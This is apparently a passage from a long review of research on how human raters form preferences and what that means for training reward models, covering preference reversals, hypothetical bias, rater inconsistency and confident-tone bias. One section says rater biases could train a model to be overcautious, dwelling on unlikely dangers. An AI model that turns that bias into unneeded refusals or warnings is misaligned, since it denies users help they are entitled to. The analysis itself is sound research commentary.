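Wilson and colleagues think the students wrote down the reasons that were easiest to put into words. On average, the students gave 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it. Their reasons for and against the paintings were more evenly balanced, although students who gave no reasons strongly preferred the paintings. The students then seem to have adopted the attitude their reasons implied, since their reasons and ratings correlated at 0.93 on average. Once the posters were at home, the reasons presumably faded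 and the students' usual taste returned.

This explanation doesn't fit all the data. It predicts regret mainly among students whose reasons had led them to a humorous poster, but students who gave reasons and still chose a painting were also less satisfied than those who chose a painting without giving reasons. The subgroups are too small to settle the matter, and the students had in effect sorted themselves into them by choosing a poster.

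Wilson and Schooler (1991) had earlier found a similar effect in *Thinking too much*, using expert opinion as the standard. They asked 49 students to judge brands of strawberry jam, and those who analysed their reasons agreed less with expert tasters. In a second study, 243 students chose university courses. Some gave reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course, and both groups chose further from expert opinion than students who did neither. Evaluating every attribute also made students distinguish less between the courses. However, a student who disagrees with an expert about jam is not necessarily wrong, so the later study measured satisfaction.

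These results complicate the narrower complaint that a ranking discards what a fuller report would keep, because asking for a written reason may change the preference it is meant to explain. A rater can easily write that an answer has clear headings or lists four causes of dizziness, but she may struggle to say why its tone suits a worried man. If a developer asks for reasons before raters choose, they could all shift towards answers whose merits are easy to state. The reward model would then learn that shift as part of their preferences.

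Asking people for their reason after they choose would avoid this problem, at least for that pair. Wilson and colleagues also cite evidence that people can focus on how they feel without disrupting their attitudes, if they don't try to explain the feeling. The problem should be smaller where the relevant reasons are easy to put into words, as they are for a can opener and perhaps for a wrong dose.

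The effect of giving reasons may also be smaller for experts. Giving reasons lowered average satisfaction from 0.21 to −0.54 on a standardised scale among students who had taken fewer art courses, but only from 0.14 to −0.02 among those who had taken more. This difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that a pharmacist might explain her choice with less risk of changing it than a contractor would.

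### Two options side by side

People's preferences between two options can reverse depending on whether they judge them side by side (joint evaluation) or each on its own (separate evaluation). In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996), 116 students said how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 20,000 entries and a torn cover, and the other had 10,000 entries and was like new. Students who saw both would pay more for the larger one, while those who saw only one tended to offer more if it was the undamaged one.

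The table shows three more examples from *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999), a review of such reversals.

| Options | Preferred side by side | Preferred when seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| A programmer with 70 programs written and a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, or one with 10 programs and an average of 4.9 | 70 programs (salary offers of $33,200 against $31,200) | 4.9 average ($32,700 against $26,800) |
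| A settlement of $600 for oneself and $800 for a neighbour, or $500 each | $600 and $800 (75% of participants) | $500 each (71%) |
| 8 ounces of ice cream in a 10-ounce cup, or 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup | 8 ounces | 7 ounces |

The ice cream study, from Hsee (1998), is the clearest case of a mistake, because when each person saw only one serving, people offered more money for the one with less ice cream. The same paper found that people would pay more for a dinner set of 24 intact pieces than for one with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and some broken ones. Both preferences reversed when people saw the two options together.

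The evaluability hypothesis explains these reversals by how hard each attribute is to judge alone. Most students know whether a grade average of 4.9 is good, but not whether 70 programs in an unfamiliar language is a lot. They therefore rely on the grades when they see only one candidate. Seeing a second candidate lets them compare the number of programs, so they give experience more weight.

Hsee tested this explanation by changing how much people knew. He asked 202 students what they would pay for two CD players, one with less distortion and one that held more discs. Among students who knew nothing about normal levels of distortion, those who saw both players offered $228 for the low-distortion player and $204 for the other, while those who saw only one offered $212 for the low-distortion player or $256 for the other. When Hsee told students the range of distortion on the market, the reversal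 disappeared. They offered more for the low-distortion player both when they saw the two side by side ($222 against $186) and when they saw only one ($222 against $177).

This laboratory task is the closest to a rater's work. Hsee and colleagues describe choice as a special case of joint evaluation, and a pairwise comparison is a choice. The man with the tablets, however, will receive only one answer. Hsee and colleagues imagine a shopper who compares two pairs of loudspeakers and buys the ugly pair because it sounds slightly better. At home, with no other pair to compare, the shopper no longer notices the better sound but still has to look at the speakers.

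By the same reasoning, a rater may reward an answer for listing seven causes of dizziness when its rival lists three. The man would not know that another answer listed fewer, though he might notice how long it took to reach the advice. This bias would push a reward model towards differences that show up only in comparison. Raters who have read hundreds of answers probably suffer from it less, since they have a sense of the usual range. For this reason, Hsee and colleagues treat joint and separate evaluation as two ends of a continuum.

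Comparison can also improve a judgement. If one answer tells the man to keep taking the tablets and the other leaves it up to him, the conflict alerts the rater to a question she might have missed in either answer alone. Hsee and colleagues conclude that joint evaluation is probably better for finding the objectively best option. They think separate evaluation may be better for predicting how people will experience something they meet on its own. On this view, pairwise comparisons are better suited to judging whether the advice about the dose is right than whether the man will find the reply patronising.

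### Scores without a yardstick

Developers could avoid the problem by asking raters to score one answer at a time, but such scores can fail to distinguish clearly between good and bad when raters have no standard to judge against. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate an applicant's potential from 0 to 10 after seeing her score on an invented exam. Students who knew nothing about the exam gave an average of 5.13 to an applicant who had scored 1,100 and 5.84 to one who had scored 1,400. When students knew that these were the worst and best possible scores, the averages were 3.04 and 8.30.

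The same insensitivity affects how much people say they will pay. In one study that Hsee and colleagues describe, people said they would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Each person saw only one of the three bird counts, so they had nothing to compare it with to judge whether it was large.

People also tend to judge a problem against others of the same kind. In another study, participants who saw one problem at a time considered cyanide fishing in coral reefs more important than multiple myeloma, a cancer, among elderly people, but those who saw both considered the cancer more important. Hsee and colleagues suggest that the cancer seemed minor for a human health problem, whereas the fishing seemed serious for an ecological one.

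This complicates Whitfill and Slocum's proposal to ask raters to put a price on each improvement. A rater sees both answers to a prompt, but if she prices one prompt's improvement at a time, she judges its size without comparing it with improvements on other prompts. She might pay at least as much to fix a terrible birthday verse as to correct a modest error in medical advice, because she compares the verse with other verses and the error with other medical errors. A reward model fitted to her payments would then give too much weight to trivial topics. Showing her several improvements from different topics together should reduce the bias.

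### Choosing and pricing

People can also change their preference when the question changes. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed this in 1971 with pairs of bets, one offering a high chance of a small win and the other a low chance of a larger one, such as a 90% chance of £10 and a 10% chance of £90, each worth £9 on average. People often chose the safer bet, yet set a higher minimum price for selling the riskier one. The standard explanation, as Hsee and colleagues recount, is that people give more weight to the size of the prize when they have to answer in money.

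Comparison may explain part of this reversal, because people usually choose between two bets but price them one at a time. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* separated the effect of the task from the effect of seeing the bets together. Whether choosing or pricing, participants favoured the riskier bets when they considered them separately and the safer ones when they considered them in pairs. In these experiments, the classic reversal disappeared once the researchers presented the bets the same way in both tasks.

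That can't be the whole explanation, because Nowlis and Simonson found reversals between choosing and rating even when people saw all the products together. People choosing a microwave oven tended to take a $139 model, while those rating how likely they were to buy each one favoured a $179 model from a better-known brand. Hsee and colleagues also describe a study of two job candidates, one with stronger technical skills and the other better with people. Most participants who chose between them took the technical candidate. Others filled in a missing score to make the two candidates equally attractive, and their answers implied a preference for the one who was better with people. One explanation is that people give more weight to the most important attribute when choosing than when working out a trade-off.

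In a reward model's training data, clicks would then exaggerate whatever raters regard as the main point of a task. If they think accuracy matters most in medical answers, a small advantage in accuracy could outweigh a large advantage in kindness. That might help the man with the tablets, but it would still be a bias. Choosing between responses is similar enough to choosing between bets or job candidates that developers can't dismiss it.

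Reversals like these led many psychologists to think that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever is salient at the time, instead of retrieving one from memory. If raters do this, clicks and prices may report different things, and adding prices to a dataset would not simply fill in what the clicks had left out. (How consistent real raters are is a question for studies of preference data.)

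### Reading about a risk and meeting it

A rater usually learns what might happen to a user by reading, while a doctor learns partly by seeing patients. Psychologists have compared these two ways of learning using simple gambles. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* gives the example of a choice between £1 for certain and a 10% chance of £10, which are both worth £1 on average. Most people who read this description take the gamble. Most people who instead learn about the options by drawing outcomes from each prefer the certain £1.

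The usual account of the first result is that people who read about a small probability act as though it were larger. Ignoring that extra money may matter less as the amount grows, the gamble seems worth £1.50 to a reader who treats the 10% chance as 15%, and 50p to someone who has drawn outcomes and treats it as 5%.

Drawing outcomes could have this effect because someone who draws five times from the gamble has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of never seeing the £10. Someone who never sees it can reasonably choose the certain £1. *Experience and rationality under risk* attributes the difference in choices to such small samples and to people's habit of giving more weight to what they saw most recently.

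*A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* reports a meta-analysis by Wulff and colleagues of experiments where people could draw as often as they liked before making one choice that counted. The percentage of people choosing an option differed between description and experience by 18.7 points on average when one option was risky and the other safe, and by 7 points when both were risky. Researchers have found similar gaps in consumer choice, medical decisions and financial risk-taking.

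Choices based on descriptions and choices based on experience also differ when no outcome is rare. *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* (Ludvig and Spetch, 2011) used risky options with two equally likely outcomes. People who read descriptions usually avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. When participants learned from experience, they instead took more risks for gains than for losses.

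Experience can lead people to underestimate rare dangers. *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience* gives the example of vaccination. Parents who read about a rare side effect may give it too much weight, while doctors who have vaccinated many children without seeing it may give it too little. Or suppose that 1 in 100 people in the same position as the man with the tablets will have a bad fall if they carry on as normal. A doctor who has treated 20 such people has an 82% chance of never having seen one of them fall. *Aberrant decision-making as a risk factor for falls in aging* discusses the gap between description and experience in relation to falls, since people learn to walk safely mainly from experience.

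This counts against the strong form of Liu's claim, that living through outcomes is what makes a judgement sound. Experience may teach someone how bad a fall is while misleading her about how often people fall. Most of the laboratory gap also seems to come from how people receive information, rather than from having something at stake. In the experiments that gave the 18.7-point difference, the practice draws did not count. In others, where every draw counted and people saw the result of only the option they had picked, the gap was 22.7 points, though the two figures come from different sets of studies.

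If raters behave like people who read about gambles, they will reward answers that dwell on unlikely dangers, and training will make the model overcautious. For possible gains, they would instead favour long shots with a large prize. However, the gambles stated exact probabilities, which most responses don't. If neither answer mentions a danger, a rater can't give it too much weight, and a rater with no experience of it may not think of it at all.

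### An episode as people remember it

People who have lived through an outcome still report on it from memory, and memory has biases too. Hsee and colleagues cite *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, a 1993 paper by Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues. According to its subtitle, this can happen when the greater pain has a better end. Hsee and colleagues group the paper with research in which people felt happy about improving trends and dejected about worsening ones.

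A related experiment in their review used salaries instead of pain. It compared two four-year job offers, one with a salary that fell each year and one with a salary that rose but paid less in total. People who saw both offers slightly preferred the higher total, but among those who saw only one, the rising salary got higher ratings. The participants never worked in either job, so the result shows a preference for improvement rather than a fault of memory.

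This matters for hindsight feedback, a judgement given after the outcome is known, which researchers have tried using in training. Suppose one man is badly dizzy for three weeks and then recovers quickly, while another has mild dizziness that gets slightly worse towards the end of the month. The first has suffered more but may look back more kindly on the advice he followed. A reward model fitted to such reports would favour advice that leads to a good ending, even if the month as a whole is worse. Whether that is a bias depends on whether the developer wants to improve people's daily lives or how they feel when they look back.

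### Saying what one would pay

Economists have measured the effect of having nothing at stake by comparing what people say they would pay with what they actually pay. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 115 such comparisons from 77 studies. On average, people overstated what they would pay by 21%. They understated it in only 16 of the comparisons.

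Other reviews give larger figures. Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, examined 83 comparisons from 28 studies, covering both consumer products and public goods such as environmental protection. Stated amounts averaged 2.6 times actual payments, but a few extreme results raised that figure, and the median ratio was only 1.35. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* reviewed 159 comparisons and found an average ratio of 3.2.

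They also seem to disagree about whether choices are more reliable than direct questions. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people made choices. Schmidt and Bijmolt found more, because choices among products overstated what people really paid by about 10 percentage points more than direct questions did. Part of the conflict comes from their definitions. Murphy and colleagues count a yes or no to a stated price as a choice, whereas Schmidt and Bijmolt count it as a direct question. Schmidt and Bijmolt's result mainly concerns conjoint analysis, in which people repeatedly choose among several versions of a product and the researcher infers what each feature is worth to them. Fitting a reward model resembles that procedure more than it resembles asking about one price, so their finding is more relevant here.

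A bias in stated amounts can change a pairwise comparison only if it inflates some options more than others. If a rater inflates the value of every answer by 21%, their order stays the same. In Schmidt and Bijmolt's model, answers to direct questions overstate what people would pay by 9% for everyday convenience goods and by 28% for speciality goods, which people put more effort into finding. Someone who would really pay $10 for an everyday item and $9 for a speciality item would then say $10.90 and $11.52, which reverses the order.

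It is also harmless if people overstate all the payments that Whitfill and Slocum collect by the same proportion, since only the relative sizes matter. Overstating some payments more than others distorts those relative sizes. By one of Murphy and colleagues' estimates, people who say they would pay $10 really would pay about that, but those who say $32.50 would pay about half that. An improvement that seems 3.25 times as valuable as another would then be worth only about 1.6 times as much. Murphy and colleagues warn that their results depend heavily on how they specify the model, and Schmidt and Bijmolt found only weak evidence that the bias grows with a product's value.

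The shoppers in these studies overstate what they would pay because they don't have to part with the money. Similarly, a rater doesn't have to make the effort that advice demands. She won't have to wait in a telephone queue to speak to the pharmacist or spend the night in an emergency department, so she may undervalue the man's reasons for wanting to avoid both. If so, comparisons would push a reward model towards thorough and burdensome advice. This is an analogy, since none of the studies asked people to judge advice for someone else. A rater with no stake in the matter may also be fairer to the man's long-term interests than he is.

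### Moral dilemmas on paper

Moral choices are harder to study with real stakes because researchers can't put lives at risk, so psychologists have relied on written dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. *What we say and what we do* describes how people are willing to accept the one death when they only have to flip a switch, but almost universally refuse when they would have to push someone off a footbridge to his death. Describing the act as more physical changes the verdict, even though participants only read about it in both versions.

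Critics doubt that such verdicts reveal much about real decisions. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* summarises the objection by Bauman and colleagues that the dilemmas don't engage participants or resemble everyday life. Many raters similarly judge answers to prompts that nobody would send in earnest.

*Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* reports that people are less willing to break a moral rule for a good result when a dilemma's options or their consequences seem implausible. Raters who find a prompt far-fetched might therefore prefer the answer that sticks to a rule, and a reward model trained on their choices could apply that preference to realistic requests. However, the dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so we can't tell whether the plausible or the implausible version distorts people's judgement. Both versions are also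 hypothetical, so the study doesn't compare hypothetical cases with real ones.

Researchers have begun to add outcomes to these tasks. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* adapted 13 dilemmas from historical events, on subjects such as assisted suicide and buying stolen records to convict tax evaders. Each choice could turn out well or badly, so participants could learn from what followed, unlike a rater who clicks on one of two answers. But nobody suffered when a participant chose badly. Participants therefore found out how their decisions turned out without having to live with them, whereas the man with the tablets will do both.

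## Studies of raters and preference datasets

Developers who collect pairwise comparisons assume that raters have preferences and that their clicks report them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that both assumptions often fail. If a rater had no preference, her click still trains the reward model as if she had one, even though no real preference was lost.

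### Answers with no opinion behind them

In 1964, Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly correlated with their answers to the same questions later. Many people seemed to have no opinion and to answer anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can change the results dramatically, but a rater who must choose one of two responses doesn't have that option.

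Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' answers into four types. In each example below, one person gave the same reply different scores out of 100 on different occasions.

| Type of answer | What lies behind it | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but answers anyway | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
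| Constructed preference | The rater forms a preference while answering, from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention distorts the answer | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
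| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, which may still be unsettled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

They see some value in constructed preferences. A rater who would choose one response in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a developer can reasonably train on, whereas a non-attitude contains nothing for a model to learn.

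To tell the types apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating a question in ways that shouldn't change the answer. Asking about the same item later can expose a non-attitude, changing the wording can expose a constructed preference, and swapping the order of two responses can expose a rater who isn't reading carefully. Asking about several items that involve the same value shows whether a rater has a coherent position on it. For pairwise comparisons, the simplest measure is how often a rater makes the same choice when she sees a pair again. A rater who guesses will repeat her choice about half the time.

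### Repeated ratings in two datasets

Raters in preference datasets seldom judge the same output twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets with something close to repeated judgements. Both contain scores out of 100, so the results are only indirect evidence about pairwise comparisons.

In PRISM, raters scored models' replies during conversations. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where the same rater scored identical replies, from the same model to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. They classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

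These numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the sample includes only inconsistent answers. The researchers also relied on their own judgement, calling a case a non-attitude mainly when they could think of no plausible reason to prefer one score to another. It is therefore unsurprising that they put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like in that category. The matching also seems to have ignored the rest of the conversation, though a rater might reasonably score "You're welcome!" higher after good advice than after bad advice.

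The overall rate of inconsistency in PRISM is unclear. In the main analysis, the same rater's scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 (20%) of 683 pairs with similar prompts. A robustness check with the same similarity threshold gives 55%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Only 65 of the 136 pairs contained identical responses, so some of the score differences may reflect differences between the responses.

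PluriHarms gives clearer evidence about how wording affects ratings. Its 100 raters judged how harmful various prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out seven pairs of similar prompts and considered three of the pairs to be the same request in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

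In the other four pairs, the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful, but raters scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher in 8% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a prompt about children tormenting a stray cat and 6 to a more graphic version.

Some of this instability disappears when a developer averages scores from many raters. 22% of raters gave two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in an app scores more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were 48.2 and 49.3. The two reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, a gap that recruiting more raters would not remove. It is debatable whether the gap is a mistake, since a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. The first asks how to increase the reactor's reactivity rapidly, while the second mentions maximising power output, which may sound more like ordinary engineering.

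### What removing inconsistent raters changes

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and shifts average scores by about 13 points. These figures depend on how they measured inconsistency. For each rater and each topic, such as self-harm, they calculated

inconsistency = (variance of her scores within the topic) / (variance expected in a random selection of her scores)

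A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a topic as they would within a random group of prompts. A lower ratio suggests that the rater has a settled view of the topic. Most raters' average ratios were below 1, which is evidence that ratings are not mostly noise.

The researchers split the raters at the median, so half the panel counts as "highly inconsistent". The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average. The paper's abstract describes this gap between the halves as the effect of filtering. But if each half supplied about the same number of ratings, removing the inconsistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points, because that average lies midway between the two halves.

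It is also unclear how Ghafouri and colleagues derived the 18.6%. In an appendix, they describe repeatedly drawing five raters and taking the majority verdict, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with draws from the whole panel, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half and for 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half, but they don't explain how these counts relate to the percentage. The simulation does support the more modest conclusion that, with only five raters per prompt, the choice of raters can change the verdict.

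The measure may also count a rater as inconsistent because she distinguishes between prompts on the same topic. Suppose one rater gives 100 to every prompt about weapons and low scores to everything else. Her scores don't vary within the topic, so her ratio is 0. Another gives 100 to a request for bomb-making instructions and 40 to a question about the history of gunpowder. Her ratio is higher, even if she would give the same scores next week, and her average is lower. The correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm score may therefore come partly from how inconsistency is measured.

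Screening out certain kinds of people probably wouldn't fix the inconsistency, since age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of it. In the researchers' statistical model of PluriHarms, the topic accounted for about half of the remaining variation and the individual rater for about a tenth.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking raters for inconsistency by repeating about 5% of items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, this adds only $250 to a budget of $5,000. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters by consistency would produce a better reward model.

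### Scores and choices from similar raters

Preference reversals in the laboratory suggest that raters might favour one response when scoring and another when choosing. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this on 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. Thirteen crowdworkers scored responses individually from 1 to 7, and another 13 chose the better response in each pair or called the two equal. The researchers pooled three people's judgements for each item and compared the scores with the choices.

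| Scores compared with choices | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same result, including ties under both methods | 41% |
| Tie under one method, a winner under the other | 45% |
| Opposite winners | 14% |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that the two methods disagree about 60% of the time. Their agreement, about 40%, is only slightly better than the 33% or so expected by chance, given how often each method produced ties and winners.

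Most of the disagreement between scores and choices involved ties, and much of it may be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the pooled choices of three others, giving half credit when only one side declared a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same measure, the pooled results from scores and choices agreed about 63% of the time, so switching methods produced about as much disagreement as switching raters. The method probably still has some effect, because two pooled results should be more reliable than one person's choices and should agree more often if both methods measure the same thing.

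The scores of the two responses were also further apart on pairs where the two methods agreed. This fits the idea that the methods disagree mainly when responses are close in quality, as random error would predict. In a further test, scores given to two responses together disagreed with the separate scores on 58% of pairs, so the disagreement between methods doesn't come simply from using numbers for one task and choices for the other.

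The method also affected which model seemed better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its choices, then used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca. People then compared the picks with responses from an OpenAI model. Alpaca's ordinary responses won 33.9% of the time, the picks based on scores won 39.2%, and the picks based on choices won 45.1%. When people scored responses individually instead, the picks based on choices no longer did better. They gained 4.3 points over ordinary responses, while the picks based on scores gained 5 points.

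A developer who uses pairwise comparisons both to train and to test a model may therefore overestimate how much the training helped. OpenAI evaluated InstructGPT largely this way, although InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3 was far too large for this effect alone to explain.

### Experts agree more when they compare paintings

The best evidence for comparisons comes from a study of art. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each category (flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures). Each expert scored the 50 paintings in a category from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. The same experts also compared 612 pairs from that category on each quality, with ties allowed. Both methods used the same paintings and experts, so neither can explain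 the difference in results, whereas different raters might explain the difference in Bansal and colleagues' study.

The experts agreed more when they made comparisons than when they gave scores. Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings show no agreement and 1 when they are identical, averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. These values correspond to average correlations of about 0.74 and 0.62 between two experts' rankings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality, and the difference tended to be larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception.

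Two features of this test favoured comparisons. Each expert compared each painting about 24 times on each quality but scored it only once, so errors in the comparisons had more chance to average out. The five-point scale also forced many of the 50 paintings into ties. Zhao, Lin and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when they equalised the number of judgements, so the larger number of comparisons doesn't fully explain it.

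But the comparisons had no common scale, as with answers to different prompts. They couldn't show whether the best landscape was better than the best figure painting, or whether any of the paintings was good. To supply a scale, Zhao, Lin and colleagues took paintings that the experts had scored similarly as fixed points, and used the comparisons to order the rest. Two methods of combining the data gave nearly identical results, with a correlation of 0.99 and an average difference of 0.16 points on the five-point scale. Without the fixed points, the average difference rose to 0.28 points.

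This supports the narrower complaint about rankings and shows a practical remedy, since a few reliable scores supplied what the comparisons lacked. It doesn't show that comparisons are more accurate, because experts can agree on a mistake. The results may not carry over to text, where an earlier study found no sign that raters agreed more when they compared responses. An expert can take in two paintings almost at once, but a rater has to remember the first answer while reading the second.

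### Errors that confident writing hides

A rater who passes every consistency test can still make the same mistake each time. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to score 900 texts for overall quality and another group to mark specific errors in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors and misstatements of what the prompt said lowered it much less.

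Asking about errors separately did not fully solve the problem. The researchers included some responses that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, although they were told to judge the facts regardless of the request. Their poor impression of the response seems to have influenced their judgement of the details. A developer who collects several scores instead of one may therefore be recording the same overall impression several times.

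In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write in a cautious or an authoritative tone. They checked a sample of the texts themselves and found that crowdworkers overlooked factual errors, especially in assertive texts. Crowdworkers also thought that cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

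Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between ratings of assertiveness and overall quality. An assertive tone may raise the score, or good answers may also sound more confident. The researchers acknowledge that they were not neutral judges of their own hypothesis. But if raters do trust a confident tone, a reward model will learn to reward it. Llama 2, the one model in the study trained with extensive human preference data, was more assertive than other models with similar quality scores. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in other ways too.

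The models in this study date from 2023. Current models probably make fewer obvious mistakes, so the errors that remain may be harder for raters to find. In the case of the man with the tablets, a contractor without medical training may well believe a fluent paragraph saying that the dizziness usually passes.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives a mathematical account of what such oversights do to a reward model. In this account, the log-odds of choosing response A over response B (the logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B) are

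log-odds = η + β · Δ

Here Δ is the difference in value that the rater would see after careful thought, β is how much of it she notices, and η is any habitual preference, such as one for headings. If η is 0, 55% of raters choose the better response both when the difference is small but easy to see (Δ = 0.2, β = 1) and when it is large but almost invisible (Δ = 10, β = 0.02). The choices depend only on the product of β and Δ, so collecting more comparisons cannot distinguish the two cases. The Bradley-Terry model treats both as a small difference in value.

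Uneven attention can put responses in the wrong order even when the majority of raters is right about each pair. Suppose answer A is best, B second and C worst. B and C are almost word for word the same, so 73% of raters see that B is better. A is written very differently and is hard to compare with either, so it wins only 55% of comparisons with each. If raters compare every pair equally often, B wins more comparisons in total than A, and a Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first.

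Xing also analysed votes from Chatbot Arena. If one score per model could fit the votes, the score gaps they imply would add up to zero around any loop of models, but the totals differ from zero by more than chance would explain. The models need not beat each other in a circle for this to happen, since the gaps between A, B and C also fail to add up to zero although every majority is right. Either uneven attention or pooling voters with different tastes would explain the pattern. In a separate dataset of visual judgements, response times gave information about the size of a difference that the choices alone did not. Developers could easily record how long raters take, though Xing's evidence doesn't show that response times would be as useful for long answers.

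### Why raters disagree

Raters can disagree without either being wrong. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disagreements from each of two preference datasets and grouped them by cause. Raters often disagreed over how long a response should be, although as a group they tend to favour longer ones. They also disagreed over format, over which users' backgrounds or goals a response should suit, and over matters of taste. Other common disagreements were over whether a model should refuse and which of two refusals was better.

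*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, divides the causes into three groups: features of the text, such as ambiguity; of the task, such as unclear instructions; and of the raters. It also separates systematic from random variation, since a model can learn only the systematic part. The causes can interact. For example, older and younger raters may read an ambiguous message differently, and each group may be consistent in its reading.

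Disagreement also makes it hard to judge a reward model by its own training data. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied an open reward model trained partly on Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 comparisons. In 26% of pairs, the model gave the higher score to the response the rater had rejected. If 84% of the labels in that dataset are right, the earlier estimate for OpenAI's raters, even a perfect reward model would contradict the other 16%. Part of the 26% would therefore reflect mistaken labels.

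Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label the responses as helpful or harmless. It agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly both before and after training on the dataset, but on only 34% of those the reward model had ranked wrongly both times. The reward model was also wrong more often when the chosen response had undesirable features or the rejected one had desirable ones. Revel and colleagues attribute part of the problem to noisy labels. But GPT-4 Turbo can also be wrong, and both models may miss something that the human rater noticed.

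### Three explanations for the same split

Raters may disagree because they have no preference, because they understand the criterion differently, or because they have different values. Suppose 100 raters have to choose the more helpful of the two answers about the tablets, and 60 choose the first. Three simplified cases produce this result:

- **No preference.** Twenty raters prefer the first answer. The other 80 see nothing to choose between the two and guess, with 40 choosing each.
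- **Different meanings.** All 100 think the assistant should give the first answer. But 40 of them take "helpful" to mean "informative", so they choose the second answer because it explains more.
- **Different values.** All 100 take "helpful" to mean the answer that the assistant should give. Sixty care more about the man's safety, and 40 care more about letting him decide for himself.

One rater's click on the first answer is compatible with all three cases, and so are all 100 clicks together. The Bradley-Terry model would give the first answer the same lead of 0.41 in every case. To find out which case applies, the developer has to ask more questions. It could show raters the pair again, and it could explain that "helpful" means the answer that the assistant should give.

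| Case | First result | Raters who repeat their choice | Result after the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 60 to 40 | about 60 | about 60 to 40 |
| Different meanings | 60 to 40 | 100 | 100 to 0 |
| Different values | 60 to 40 | 100 | 60 to 40 |

Showing raters the same pair again identifies those who guess, but it can't distinguish raters who understand a criterion differently from raters who have different values. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each rater can still choose consistently when shown the pair again. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria and checking statistically whether groups of raters respond differently to the same items.

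Each cause of disagreement needs a different response. If most raters are guessing, the developer can drop the pair or give it less weight. If they understand the instructions differently, the developer should rewrite the instructions. If they have different values, better instructions won't produce agreement, and the developer has to either preserve the split or decide whose judgement should count. Treating differences in values as noise would remove the information the developer needs to represent a minority.

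Real disagreements are rarely this clear. A rater may remember her first click and repeat it, which makes a guess look like a stable preference. A constructed preference can also look stable if the same heading catches her eye each time. Raters who all overlook a dangerous dose will pass both tests. To find that mistake, the developer needs someone who knows the right dose, or a record of what happened to the man after he followed the advice.

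## Training experiments in which the judge sees the outcome

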